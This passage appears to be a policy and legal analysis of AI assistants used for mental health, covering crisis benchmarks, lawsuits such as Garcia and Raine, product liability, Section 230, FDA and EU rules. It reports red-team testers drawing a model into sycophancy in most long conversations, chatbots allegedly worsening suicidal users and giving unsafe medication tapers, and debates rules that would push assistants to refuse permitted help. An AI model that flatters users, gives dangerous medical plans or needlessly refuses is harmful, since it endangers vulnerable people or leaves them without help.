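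The evidence on very long conversations is thinner. In the main DistressBench test, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single exchanges, but almost all of the longer conversations had just three user messages. Rein and colleagues also released 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave. They succeeded in 18, most often by drawing it into sycophancy. Twenty hostile conversations with one small model can't show how often ordinary users get the same result. OpenAI says that its models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but that figure comes from the company's own test. None of these tests comes close to covering someone who talks to an assistant every evening for months.

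They also mostly measure emergencies. None of them assesses a schedule for stopping sertraline, or whether the next bus ride is too hard for someone with panic disorder. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, built with more than 80 licensed experts, is an attempt to cover ordinary conversations as well. Common Sense Media (2026) also looked at some ordinary conversations when it tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers. It found that Claude reliably offered crisis resources and held firm when users pushed back, but still advised teenagers not to use Claude for mental health support because it often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer them to someone else.

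### Whether general assistants help

A model could pass every crisis test without improving anyone's mental health. Showing that an assistant treats panic disorder would take a randomised, sham-controlled trial like Rejoyn's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cite no such trial in their accounts of their safeguards. The Therabot trial doesn't show that general-purpose assistants work, because it tested a chatbot built for therapy.

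*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the study couldn't show whether using one was better than not using one.

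There are weaker reasons to expect some benefit. General assistants are available late at night and can explain breathing exercises and CBT techniques that work when people learn them from books or therapists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found that emotional support was a common strength across ten models. The users were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether the support eases real people's panic attacks.

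Evidence of harm is also incomplete. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to medical questions and rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers and 5% of Claude's as unsafe. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics, so the rates may not apply to advice about antidepressants. SmarterArticles also describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on mental health harms from chatbots. The researchers identified 22 types of harm but could not say how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

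The deaths behind recent lawsuits show that serious failures may have happened, but not how often. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal intent. Some would die even if every reply were excellent, and others may be alive because of a reply that nobody reported. Measuring an assistant's effect would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use one. Developers have the conversation logs, but they would also need to know what happened to people afterwards, which the logs rarely show.

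## Liability for harm from a foreseeable use

A court can award damages without knowing whether assistants help people on average, because it has to decide whether one product injured one person and whether the company should pay. Suppose the assistant in the panic attack case gives the woman a plan for stopping sertraline in four days, when her doctor would have taken several weeks. On the sixth day she gets dizzy, falls down the stairs and breaks her hip. The company's intent determines whether the assistant is a medical device, but her claim depends much more on what the company could have foreseen. It might therefore succeed even if the company never meant anyone to plan treatment with its product.

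### What a claimant must prove

American product liability is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised it in 1998 in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Courts don't have to follow the Restatement, but many adopt parts of it.

Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The woman would have to describe a safer assistant that the company could have built, such as one that explains why people come off sertraline slowly but leaves the schedule to her prescriber. The company could answer that people who can't reach a doctor would then stop taking the drug without a plan, and a jury would have to weigh the two designs. The claim is easier in California.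 Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. She can also win there by showing that the assistant was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

A failure-to-warn claim under section 2(c) is similar, but the claimant points to a missing instruction or warning instead of a safer design. The woman would also have to show that a warning would have prevented her fall. A sentence in terms of service that she never opened would not have prevented it, but a warning beside the schedule, telling her to call her doctor first, might have. If she had seen that warning and ignored it, this claim would probably fail. Her design claim could survive, because under the Restatement a company cannot rely on a warning about a danger that it could reasonably have removed from the design.

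Negligence concerns the company's conduct. A plaintiff must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and caused her injury as a result. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding both whether the duty exists and which harms the company must pay for. Evidence that the company released the model without testing its advice about antidepressants would help her case.

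A company can't escape any of these claims just by calling the use a misuse. Under the Restatement, it must consider foreseeable misuse when it designs a product, though it need not guard against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse". For example, a chair maker should expect people to stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs. Developers that have published counts of their users' emotional conversations would struggle to argue that they couldn't foresee a question about an antidepressant.

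These claims are weak when nobody is physically hurt. American courts restrict damages for purely emotional harm, so if the assistant had only given the woman a year of useless CBT, she would probably recover nothing.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway mostly refused (*Order*, 2025). Because a judge must assume at this stage that the complaint's allegations are true, the court decided only that the remaining claims could succeed if Garcia proved them. It did not find that Character.AI caused the death.

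The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would have ended the product liability claims. Judge Conway noted that courts generally don't classify ideas, words or images as products. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages, characters with human mannerisms, and no way for users to report problems or exclude indecent content. The harm came through conversations, but she reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. That reasoning favors claimants, since almost anything a chatbot writes is possible only because of some design choice.

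On negligence, Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, which is one of the usual grounds for a duty to prevent suicide. The court still found a duty, because Florida law requires a company that creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" it can control to take precautions against it, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers before they released the app. Her claim for failure to warn also survived, because she said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks.

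The judge also allowed a claim for deceptive practices. Garcia alleged that the app recommended characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist" as though they were real professionals. But she had not specifically alleged that her son believed they were licensed, so the claim depended on his belief that the characters were real people. The judge dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

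The case ended without a trial. On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit. Other judges may find the 2025 order persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

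### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son died. Their case concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that he began using it for homework and gradually confided in it.

The parents allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model their son used, to maximise engagement through memory and human-like cues, and that this made minors more vulnerable. According to BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, they also allege that the company rushed its safety testing and failed to warn families about psychological dependency. Their complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The *First Amended Complaint* pleads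 design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, because strict liability does not require the parents to prove that OpenAI was careless.

The complaint's most important allegation for foreseeability is that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. If that is true, the company's own software had identified this particular user as at risk, and the parents can argue that a reasonably designed system would have responded to the flags.

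OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that, by his own account, he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Another defence attributes the death to "unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI also said that its terms require users to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

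Banning a use in the terms of use is weak evidence that the company couldn't foresee it, because companies usually ban things they expect some customers to try. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it and the jury should regard it as the sole cause of the harm. A distressed teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide is not extraordinary in that sense, especially if the company had built software to detect such conversations.

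A company also usually cannot use a contract to avoid responsibility for injuries. Under Section 18 of the Restatement, sellers of new products cannot use disclaimers or waivers to defeat injury claims, and minors can generally cancel contracts they have made. OpenAI might still persuade a jury to reduce the damages by arguing that the user was partly at fault, but that argument is hard to make about a suicidal 16-year-old.

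In October 2025, six months after Adam died, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show suicidal intent. The parents therefore need earlier records to prove what the company knew before his death. Safeguards that OpenAI added later may be more useful to them. Since Ault v. International Harvester (1974), California juries in strict liability cases have been able to hear about later improvements as evidence that the original design was defective, although the state's rules of evidence bar that use in negligence cases.

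No jury has considered any of this yet. Early in 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) grouped Raine with similar suits from several counties to be handled together in San Francisco. There were 12 of them, and the court paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By a hearing on 24 July there were about two dozen, and claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge was still planning how to run the litigation, which could last for years.

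### Other cases in 2026

The suit closest to the panic attack case concerns epilepsy. In October 2026, the parents of a woman who died earlier that year sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and thereby practised medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). That July, a Florida pastor had sued OpenAI over medical advice that he says made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Neither suit depends on a crisis that a suicide detector would catch. If the claimants can prove what they allege, they will also have a simpler case on causation than the Raines, because doctors can testify about what happens when someone stops a medicine or delays treatment.

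Claimants are also trying theories that don't depend on calling ChatGPT a product. The family in Shamblin v. OpenAI, filed in November 2025, claims among other things that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed therapist (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking", the doctrine that someone who volunteers to protect another person must do it with reasonable care. A developer that monitors chats for signs of crisis could therefore be liable for monitoring them badly, even though it might have had no duty to start. Courts limit this liability to cases where the careless effort increased the danger or somebody relied on it.

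Two early rulings against OpenAI were procedural or temporary. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI wanted the court to defer to a state case about the killing, but the judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

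In a Florida suit over a university shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The outcome may depend on how specific foresight has to be. A company can rarely predict what one user will do, but it can know that some of its hundreds of millions of users will be suicidal and some will be taking sertraline. The Florida rule that Judge Conway applied requires only this general kind of foresight. The rule probably helps people harmed by their own use of a product more than people attacked by a user, since courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for a stranger's crime.

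Besides private claimants, the Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI, in a consumer protection case that also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

### Causation when someone dies by suicide

Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation, because the person had chosen to die. The main exceptions covered defendants who had custody of the person, such as hospitals, and defendants who had caused a mental state that left the person unable to resist the impulse to suicide. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to hold a church liable after its pastors counselled a suicidal young man without referring him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that if pastors who offer counselling have no duty to refer, a company that offers a general assistant has none either.

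The Raines would answer that they are suing because ChatGPT allegedly made their son's condition worse, not because it failed to rescue him. A defendant who adds to a danger has long had a weaker defense than one who fails to remove it, so the content of the conversations is crucial. The comparison with the pastors in Nally would fit a chatbot that gave a helpline number and changed the subject, but not one that encouraged a user to harm himself.

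A family also has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death. An earlier illness doesn't rule this out, because a defendant can be liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, but the company can argue to the jury that the illness caused the death. Chat logs provide an unusually full record of what the person read and wrote, and an expert can point to replies after which the person's condition got worse. The logs can't show what the person would have done with a better chatbot or none. In California, since January 2026, AB 316 has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

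### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects social media companies because their users write the posts. A chatbot's developer has a much weaker claim to this protection because its own model composes the reply, and the statute defines anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A personal schedule for stopping sertraline, for example, is hard to describe as only a rearrangement of the model's training data and the user's prompt, though a developer could argue that it is. Judge Conway's order in Garcia doesn't discuss Section 230.

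Claims about design can avoid the statute even when users write the content. In litigation over social media addiction, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let families sue over weak age checks and missing parental controls, but not over endless feeds (*Order granting and denying in part* (2023)). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes Garcia as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot. In February 2026, the social media companies failed to stop a Kentucky school district's claims from moving towards trial (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026)).

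The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. An award of damages can punish speech just as a fine can, and courts have often rejected claims that a song, film or game led someone to suicide or murder. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds a great deal of precedent for Character Technologies' use of this argument. FIRE, a free speech group, stresses in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that people now use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge, so a ruling about one companion app could affect all of these uses. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued instead that model output is not speech, because a statistical process generates it without human intent.

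Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words that a model strings together express anything. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points to the qualifier "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the argument again. TLPC's position seems too strong, because a state that could punish any chatbot answer it disliked would control much of what people read.

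Relying on users' rights gives developers a tactical advantage, because a company that claimed a chatbot's replies as its own speech would find it hard to argue under Section 230 that somebody else had provided them.

For ordinary health advice, the distinction between design and content matters more than whether output counts as speech. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopaedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the claim concerned the book's ideas. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to yield its intended result might also be a product. The sertraline schedule is text, like the encyclopaedia, but the assistant produced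 it for one patient from her own details, and she used it much as a pilot uses a chart. The chart seems the better comparison, although a general assistant has no single intended result.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a suit over false statements by its AI. Defamation claims always concern content, so the case suggests that a developer may be liable for a model's words as well as an app's features. It is only a partial guide to liability for bad medical advice, because defamation is a long-established exception to free speech protections.

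### Who pays when two firms are involved

OpenAI both develops its model and offers it to users in ChatGPT. If a smaller company had built the woman's assistant on another firm's model, she could sue the smaller company, but it might have no money to pay damages. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

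Garcia used this rule against Google. Judge Conway wrote that it wouldn't have been enough to allege that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. The judge let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed AI technology and computing that the app could not have run without. A developer that only sells access to its model on standard terms has a better defence. That defence would be weaker if the model had given the same dangerous schedule in the developer's own tests, since the defect would then have been in the component from the start. If the smaller company had removed a safeguard or told the model to answer every medical question, most of the blame would move to that company.

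### What off-label cases teach

Drug companies may have to warn about uses that they don't intend, and they have long faced claims over uses that the FDA never approved. In Proctor v. Davis (1997), an Illinois appeals court held Upjohn liable after a doctor injected one of its steroids near a patient's eye, an unapproved use, and the patient lost the sight in that eye. Upjohn had known about the practice for years and had received reports of injuries, but it did not warn doctors adequately. The FDA may also require a drug's label to warn about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for it and it carries a significant risk.

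Knowledge of the danger can also increase the damages. The jury in Proctor awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant in addition to compensating the victim. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists knowing of a danger and failing to warn users among the grounds on which courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases. But Upjohn had also encouraged the use, which a developer that says nothing about antidepressants hasn't done.

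The precedents help less in deciding whom to warn. A drug company normally has to warn only the prescriber, whom courts call a learned intermediary, and the prescriber advises the patient. A person who consults an AI assistant alone has no intermediary. Section 6(d) of the Restatement requires a manufacturer to warn patients directly when it has reason to know that no health care provider is in a position to reduce the risk. Courts applied this idea to mass vaccinations in the 1960s, when people queued for a dose without seeing their own doctor. People who ask an assistant medical questions late at night are in a similar position, so its developer has a good reason to warn them directly.

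Off-label cases also offer little guidance on design, because a court can decide whether a steroid's label was adequate without asking the company to develop a different steroid. Claimants in chatbot cases mostly want a different model, and drug law does little to help courts decide how different it should be.

### When approval blocks a claim

FDA approval of a medical device can take away a patient's right to damages. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on the device that differ from or add to the FDA's, and the Supreme Court counts a duty under state injury law as such a requirement. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated limit. The court barred his claims because the catheter had premarket approval. He could have sued only over a breach of the FDA's own requirements. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996),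 the court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker part with 510(k) clearance because that process tests mainly for equivalence, not safety.

| FDA status of the product | Effect on state injury claims |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Bars most of them, unless the company broke the FDA's own requirements |
| 510(k) clearance | Leaves most of them in place |
| De Novo request granted | Less settled, because special controls might bar some claims |
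| Never reviewed, like a general assistant | Gives no protection under device law |

The Supreme Court justified the bar on the ground that the FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients against its risks, while a jury sees only the patient who was hurt. That argument is much weaker for a use the agency never considered. Yet in Caplinger v. Medtronic (2015), a federal appeals court barred the claims of a woman whose surgeon had used an approved spinal device in an unapproved way, although she alleged that Medtronic had promoted that use. Other courts have allowed some similar claims. If an AI therapist had premarket approval for panic disorder and misadvised a patient about sertraline, its maker could cite Caplinger against the patient's claims. If a general assistant that no regulator had examined gave the same advice, the patient could sue its developer.

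In principle, the protection in Riegel gives firms a reason to seek review, but few therapy products would benefit. Rejoyn has 510(k) clearance and reSET went through the De Novo route, so neither can count on it. The developer of a general assistant would need premarket approval for a product with no fixed indication, which is hardly a realistic way to avoid lawsuits.

### The new Product Liability Directive in Europe

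Injured users in the European Union will soon have a claim that doesn't depend on a product's intended purpose. The Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud and whether or not the user pays for it. The 1985 directive still covers products already on sale, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Replacing the model behind an assistant might well be such a modification.

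A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. They must also consider how the product is presented and how its ability to learn after release affects its safety. A disclaimer can lower what people are entitled to expect, but it can't be decisive, as it nearly can be under the EU's device rules.

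A developer could still argue that the sertraline schedule is information, which is not a product under Recital 13 of the directive. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a dangerous health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when the author had meant minutes. The woman could reply that the newspaper merely carried somebody's advice, while the assistant is software that generated the advice, and the directive treats AI systems as products. Her argument is probably better, but the courts will have to decide.

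The directive covers death and physical injury as well as "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A relapse of panic disorder that needs treatment could qualify even without physical injury, but ordinary distress would not. This differs materially from American law for people whose only injury from a chatbot's bad therapy is psychological.

She would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of advice on medicines. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it unless the company rebuts the presumption. In a suicide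 case, these rules would help a family prove what was wrong with the model, but they would probably help less with proving the person's state of mind, which is difficult for reasons that have little to do with software.

A company can't use its terms to exclude this liability, though a court may reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault. If a deployer built the assistant on another firm's defective model, the woman could claim the full amount from either firm and leave the two to divide the cost.

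## Should duties follow foreseeable use?

Injury law considers what a company could foresee, but it applies only after someone gets hurt. Of the rules that apply earlier, device law depends mainly on the company's intent, and the safety statutes deal mostly with suicide and children.

Proposals for earlier duties differ in what would trigger them. Some commentators would regulate only what a company claims. Others would treat a chatbot as a medical device once many people use it as therapy and its maker knows this. Clinicians' organisations mostly want specific safety duties that don't depend on device status. The remaining option is to rely on injury suits, perhaps with legal protection (a "safe harbour") for companies that meet a set standard. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* finds no broad consensus on where a wellness feature becomes a clinical function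 or which rules should apply to which products.

### Regulate only what companies claim

*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, accepts that Rejoyn should meet a high standard because its makers sell it as a treatment for depression. Mental health chatbots teach coping skills and CBT-style reframing, but they "do not claim and are not intended to treat any specific medical condition". Classifying them as medical devices would add an annual registration fee of $11,423 and the much larger cost of testing and reporting. Companies would pass these costs on to people who already struggle to find a therapist.

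A rule that bases a company's duties on its advertising has practical advantages. The company controls its advertising but not what a billion people type. Officials can check advertisements without reading anyone's conversations, and the rule gives developers no reason to make their assistants refuse distressed users. It also treats chatbots like self-help books, which may explain cognitive behavioral therapy to anyone as long as the publisher doesn't promise a cure.

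Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, took a similar view of general assistants in January 2026. He said that if a product simply provides information "like ChatGPT or Google", "we're not going to outrun that lion" (MeriTalk, *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*). His remark is partly about what the agency can manage, and a use can be dangerous even if it is too widespread for the FDA to police.

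The essay's own evidence weakens its argument. To show that chatbots help, it cites the Therabot trial, in which symptoms of depression fell by 51%. But the participants in that comparison had depression, so the chatbot was acting as a treatment. The essay also says that these chatbots don't tailor medical interventions, but the assistant in the panic attack case chooses the next bus ride based on how the last one went.

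A claims-only rule also assumes that people can judge products for themselves, but Palmer and Schwan (2025) argue in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* that few people have the time or expertise to assess a therapy tool. They also argue that an unregulated market rewards companies for appearing to protect data, whether or not they do.

The bigger problem with a claims-only rule is that it gives developers a reason to stay silent about how people use their products. Suppose a developer learns that millions of people ask its assistant about panic attacks. It could publish a guide to using the assistant safely for anxiety, with a warning not to change any medication on the assistant's advice. But the guide might look like a claim that the assistant is for anxiety, so the developer's lawyers would probably advise against it. Reason's essay mostly defends apps built for mental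 health and says that ChatGPT and Claude were not specifically designed for sensitive conversations. Yet its rule would protect those general assistants most, because their developers make the fewest claims.

### When the declared product leaves

Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026, citing uncertainty over whether Britain had a route for such wellness products, while general assistants remained available. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked former users where they had then gone for support. General assistants were the main source for 27%, while 26% said they had not sought support. Only 8% relied mainly on a private therapist and 5% on the National Health Service. Among people who had turned to general assistants, 78% chose them for instant access, and fewer than one in five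 because they seemed more helpful than the alternatives.

Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot, and only 5.3% of the people they invited responded. Respondents had used Ash more than non-respondents. The survey also had no measure from before the withdrawal, so some respondents may already have been using ChatGPT. The survey is still the most direct evidence of what happens when a rule removes a dedicated app but not general assistants, and it gives no sign that most users moved to human care.

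Reason could use this result to argue that Britain should have made it easier for Ash to stay, and advocates of stricter rules could use it to argue that ChatGPT should have faced the same scrutiny. The survey supports treating the two products more equally, but it can't show whether to do that by regulating Ash less or ChatGPT more.

### Treat common, known use as intended use

Researchers at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, urged the FDA to start from how people use language models. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) found in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that these models regularly work as mental health tools "regardless of how they are labeled". In their view, everyday use complicates the FDA's idea of intended use and how it weighs benefits against risks and judges performance after release.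 They argue that once a chatbot simulates a clinician or delivers structured therapy, calling it a wellness product no longer reflects the risk.

Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, and Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, describe a similar problem. In *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps* (2024), they warned that people in crisis sometimes seek help from these apps and receive replies that increase the danger, and that US regulation is poorly equipped to handle this. *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (2025) added the risk of extreme attachment. In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas says that regulators separated wellness products from medical devices before AI made it easy to use a product for much more than its maker advertises.

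The case for going further and applying device law is that a patient's risk depends on how she uses a product. The woman faces the same danger from a bad sertraline schedule whether or not the developer advertised the assistant for that purpose. If the developer knows that many people ask for such schedules and keeps offering the assistant, it has arguably accepted the use. Martin and Peile make this argument about ChatGPT Health in a piece for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center.

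One objection is that publishers of medical websites and books also know why people use their material. Martin and Peile answer that WebMD shows everyone the same page, whereas a health chatbot fits its answer to one person's records, so people assume the answer applies medical knowledge accurately. But the answer's accuracy depends on how well they describe their symptoms. This is a good reply for the sertraline schedule, because a reader of a book has to decide whether a passage applies to her, while an assistant makes that judgement for her. The reply is weak for the breathing exercise, which would be the same in a book. It also suggests that a duty should apply to personal advice and not to a type of company, since search engines now write answers too.

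If duties applied only to developers who knew that people used their models for mental health care, developers would have a reason not to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic have published counts of their users' emotional conversations. Under such a rule, those counts would be admissions of knowledge, and a rival that had never looked would be less likely to face the duties. The main reason to prefer *foreseeable* use to *known* use as the test is that it removes this incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would expect. But any developer of a capable assistant can expect some people to use it as a therapist, so the test would cover nearly all of them unless the use also had to be common.

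Device status would probably also make assistants refuse therapeutic conversations. A developer that couldn't get its assistant authorised would have to block them, as Australia's guidance already suggests. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) strongly criticises these products, but accepts that some young people and other vulnerable users may have no other private or psychologically safe outlet. Palmer and Schwan add that regulation won't stop determined people from "digital self-medication". Someone whose usual assistant refuses to help could download an open model with no safeguards.

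### Where to set the threshold

"Common" can mean a large share of a product's users or a large number of people, and the two meanings cover different products. The table uses assumed figures for a general assistant and a dedicated therapy app.

| | General assistant | Dedicated app |
|---|---|---|
| Total users | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Share who use it for therapy | 2% | 100% |
| People who use it for therapy | 20 million | 100,000 |
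| Rule based on share (more than half of users) | Not covered | Covered |
| Rule based on numbers (at least 1 million people) | Covered | Not covered |

The assistant has 200 times as many therapy users as the app, so the app would have to be 200 times as dangerous per person to do as much harm. If bad advice seriously injured one in 100,000 therapy users of each product every year, it would injure 200 of the assistant's users and one of the app's, but the rule based on share would regulate only the app.

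The outcome under that rule can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the assistant gained another billion users who only wanted help with emails, the share using it for therapy would fall from 2% to 1%, but the same 20 million people would still be doing so.

Regulators still have reason to consider what share of a product's users use it for mental health care. When nearly everyone uses a product for one purpose, that is good evidence of what it is for, as with the glove maker whose only customer bought gloves for medical work. Share also matters because strict rules for the assistant could inconvenience 980 million people who never discuss their mental health with it. A rule based only on the number of users would not cover a reckless app until it had a million of them.

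A law could avoid both gaps by covering a product that meets either test, with duties suited to each. The developer of a dedicated app might have to show that its therapy works, and the developer of an assistant might have to test its most dangerous kinds of advice. EU law already bases some duties on size. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks that smaller ones don't have to assess.

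A regulator could estimate the number of therapy users with a survey, without anyone reading their chats. If 2% of a random sample of 10,000 users said they used the assistant for therapy, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. For an assistant with 1 billion users, that means a total of roughly 17 million to 23 million. The wording of the question would probably affect the estimate more than sampling error, as it does in existing surveys. The regulator would have to fix the wording in advance, because otherwise each company would choose the version that gave the lowest number.

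### Impose safety duties without device status

The American Psychological Association wants standards for all digital tools that people use for mental health, "regardless of intent", and suggests that several agencies might have to share the work. De Freitas proposes that companies explain how they prepare for rare but dangerous conversations, and that they justify making a chatbot seem human. He also advises them to test updates first on users who are less attached to the chatbot, because a sudden change in its personality can distress people who rely on it.

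Duties based on foreseeable use can target particular dangers. A regulator could require developers to test a new model's advice on stopping antidepressants before release, but require nothing special for breathing exercises. The duty would apply equally to the developers of Ash and ChatGPT, and neither could avoid it by making fewer claims about its product.

A duty based on foreseeable use only works if it doesn't depend on the developer's intent. But the firmest demand in the association's advisory, for independent audits of safety and efficacy before release, covers models "intended for wellness or mental health support". A developer of a general assistant would reply that its model has no such purpose, and the audits would not cover the product with the most users.

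The American Medical Association (AMA) has asked Congress for duties with a wider reach. Its *AI chatbots and mental health* calls for all chatbots to identify suicidal thoughts reliably and refer users to help. It also calls for privacy rules for any chatbot that people "could reasonably" use for mental health support, which is close to a foreseeable-use test. But the AMA would forbid chatbots to diagnose or treat mental health conditions, including by recommending medication.

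The ban on treatment would bring back the problem of refusals. A cautious developer would block the woman's CBT exercises as well as her sertraline schedule, because both arguably treat panic disorder. The Medical Association accepts that many patients can't find or afford care and sees potential in purpose-built tools, but the ban makes no provision for someone who has only a general assistant at eleven at night. A duty to answer safely would serve her better. The assistant could warn her against stopping sertraline suddenly, tell her to ask her doctor or a pharmacist before changing the dose, and describe the symptoms that need urgent attention.

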